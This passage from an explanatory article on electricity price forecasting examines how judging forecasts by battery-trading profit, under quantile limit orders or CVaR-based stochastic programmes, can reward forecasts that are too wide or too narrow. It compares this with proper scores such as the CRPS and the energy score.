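| €90, €100 | 90% | 15.4 | 12.9 | 10.1 |

When the price difference is large, nearly every trade is profitable and the widest forecast earns the most. When it is small, the loose limits of the 90% setting allow too many bad trades, and an overconfident forecast earns the most. The honest forecast has the highest expected profit of the three in only one of the four rows. A trader could work out the best limits from it, but the trading rule sets them at fixed quantiles instead.

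The specialised network may have beaten TabPFN-3 because TabPFN-3's distributions were too wide, but this is not proven. At the 80% setting in Germany, the network traded on 1,346 of 1,826 days, more often than TabPFN-3, which is consistent with that explanation. But Lipiecki and Weron evaluate accuracy with the CRPS and two point-forecast errors, and none of these isolates the width of the distributions.

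Model selection can also reward wide forecasts. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, chose among nine models each day by their performance over the previous 30 days. Selecting by coverage at the trading limits earned more per MWh than selecting by pinball loss at almost all interval levels. Coverage here means that both prices were on the right side of their limits, which a forecaster can achieve more often by widening the distributions.

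The limits also cause a problem because they apply to each hour separately. Suppose an unexpected lull in the wind raises all of the day's prices by €30. The battery would earn almost the same, yet the buy order fails because the price is above its limit. If the two hours always move together, the orders at the 50% setting go through with probability 0.75 − 0.25 = 50% instead of 56%. Positive correlation makes the battery's profit safer, but with separate limits it also makes the battery trade less. Hirsch and Ziel note that the linked orders offered on the European exchange EPEX SPOT depend on the combined cash flow of the two trades, so they would not fail for this reason.

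### Trading on whole price paths

Hirsch and Ziel replace the quantile rule with a stochastic programme, an optimisation over many possible outcomes. The forecaster supplies an ensemble of price paths for the day, and the programme calculates the profit from each pair of hours on every path. A risk-neutral trader chooses the pair with the highest average profit. A cautious trader maximises the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average profit on the worst paths, such as the worst 10%. The orders have no limits. A larger version of the programme allows several trades a day and batteries that take one, two or four hours to charge.

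Even this profit is not a strictly proper score, because many wrong forecasts have the same expected profit as the true distribution, though none has a higher one. For a risk-neutral trader with a one-hour battery, any forecast that puts the lowest and highest average prices in the right hours leads to the same trade as the true distribution, whatever prices it gives for the other 22 hours. The same forecast could do very badly with a four-hour battery, whose trades depend on more of those hours.

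That guarantee depends on choosing hours by their average prices. Lipiecki and Weron choose them by the median, and then an honest forecast can lead to less profit than another forecast, even without limits. Suppose the 6 pm price is €80 nine times in ten and €480 otherwise, as in the earlier example, and the 8 pm price is always €100. A trader who compares the honest medians, €80 and €100, would sell at 8 pm for €100, but selling at 6 pm would earn €120 on average.

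Hirsch and Ziel traded on seven forecasts of German prices, including the four in the section on the energy score. For risk-neutral trading, profits agreed with the scores, and the three versions of their main model earned the most. For cautious trading, the rankings by profit and by score differed. The simpler model that reuses past errors had a much worse CRPS but earned the most when the trader maximised the average of the worst 10% or 25% of outcomes.

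The simpler model's profits came with more risk than it forecast. On the worst-10% setting, daily profits should have fallen below the model's stated floor on 10% of days, but they did on about 32%. For the main model with one correlation matrix, the share was between 16% and 19%. The simpler model takes its errors from its own training data, where they are usually smaller than on new days. A trader who relies on it probably underestimates the risk and trades more boldly, which earns more on average. Judging forecasts by total profit alone can therefore favour ones that are too wide when trading uses quantile limits, and ones that are too narrow when it uses a cautious stochastic programme.

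Dividing profit by risk does not solve this. The climatological forecast had by far the worst CRPS of the seven, 56.3, but its cautious trades had a surprisingly high ratio of average profit to the standard deviation of profit.

The number of trades allowed also affects the comparison. When the battery could spread its energy over several trades, cautious trading became more profitable, especially with the climatological forecast and with the version of the main model that treats hours as independent. Spreading the trades reduces risk even if the forecaster gets the dependence between hours wrong, so a test with one trade per day exaggerates the benefit of modelling that dependence.

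### Choosing what to rank forecasts by

Profit is a more relevant measure than the CRPS for someone who owns one battery, trades it by a fixed rule and has no other use for the forecast. The CRPS includes errors in all 24 hours, but a one-hour battery uses only two hours, so much of the accuracy measured by the CRPS doesn't help the owner. For example, TabPFN-3's CRPS was 14.5% better, but its profit without limits was only 1.1% higher.

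An error that barely matters to one user of a forecast can matter a lot to another. A forecast that is €50/MWh too high all day costs the battery almost nothing, but a retailer who buys one MWh every hour would overestimate the day's bill by €1,200. Maciejowska and colleagues point out that many companies buy their forecasts and share them among generation, trading and risk management departments, each with different costs. Hirsch and Ziel argue that a forecast with a good strictly proper score is more likely to remain useful when the battery or the trading rule changes.

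Profit tests also have to distinguish between models that earn nearly the same. In *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026), the best method earned 74,000 rupees a year more than a regression forecast for a 1 MW battery in India. That gain was 23% of the profit the regression had missed, but only about 1% of what perfect foresight would have earned. A few unusual days can hide or reverse a difference that small.

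Hirsch and Ziel recommend reporting proper scores, diagnostics of the decision and profits together. One useful diagnostic scores forecasts of profit instead of the profit itself. Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, do this for a battery that buys in one fixed hour and sells in another. Each path in an ensemble gives one possible profit, so the whole ensemble gives a predictive distribution of profit. They compute the CRPS of this distribution and average it over all 276 pairs of hours. The score remains proper because every forecaster faces the same trades. It also depends on how the prices in the two hours move together.

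In Weron and Maciejowska's German results for 2022 to 2024, a method based on quantile regression had the best CRPS for prices, 16.23, against 16.42 for a method that adds the errors of whole past days to its point forecasts. The quantile method also had the best energy score, even though it treats the hours as independent. Weron and Maciejowska measure distances in that score by adding up the absolute differences over the 24 hours instead of using the Euclidean length. This makes the energy score the sum of the hourly CRPS values, so it ignores dependence between hours. The method with whole-day errors was still better for battery trading, particularly when operating costs are high enough that the trader must decide whether to trade at all. It also had the better pinball loss in the outer tenths of the distribution, so dependence may not be the only reason it did better in trading.
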